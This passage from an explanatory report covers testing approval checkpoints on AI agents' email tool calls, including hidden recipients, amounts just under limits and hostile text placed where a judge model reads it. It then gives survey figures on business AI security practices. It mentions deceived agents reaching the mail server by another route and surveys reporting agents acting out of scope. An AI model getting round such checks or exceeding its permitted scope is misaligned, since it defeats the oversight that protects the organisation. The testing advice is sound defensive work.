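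The tester should count "Ask" separately. It stops a harmful call only if the person answering refuses it, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

If the checkpoint is ordinary code, repeating a call gives the same answer, so the tester needs many different calls, including ones with hidden recipients, unusual address formats and amounts just under a limit. If a judge model makes some of the decisions, the tester should also repeat each call and include hostile text wherever the judge could read it.

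Testers should send some calls through the whole system using a test account, so that they can check the mail server for refused messages that went out anyway. This may happen because the system flags a problem but carries on, a failure Swift warns of, or because a deceived agent has another route, such as a script that contacts the mail server directly.

Even a low rate of blocked legitimate calls can cause problems. If a company's agents make 2,000 legitimate calls a day, a 1% rate stops 20 of them. AWS warns that teams may weaken or turn off overly broad filters, so a rule that looks strict in a test may not stay in place for long.

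### How many organisations do this

The best figures come from Britain and cover AI in general, not agents. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. About 7% of all British businesses therefore had an interest in AI and practices for managing its risks.

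The survey also suggests that many businesses would struggle with the first and last steps above. Only 29% had a list of their critical assets, and 25% had a formal plan for responding to incidents. Among large businesses, the figures were 70% and 76%.

Surveys about agents are newer, but many have links to companies that sell security products. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reports, 84% claimed to see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed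 a permission review.

Figures for incidents are even less reliable. Mascellino (2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act out of scope. Economist Enterprise (2026), in research supported by the security company Rubrik, found that 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident related to agents. The surveys measured different things, and a company that can't audit its agents would have to guess its answers to both. It could learn more by picking one of last week's tool calls at random and trying to trace it back to the request and the email that led to it.
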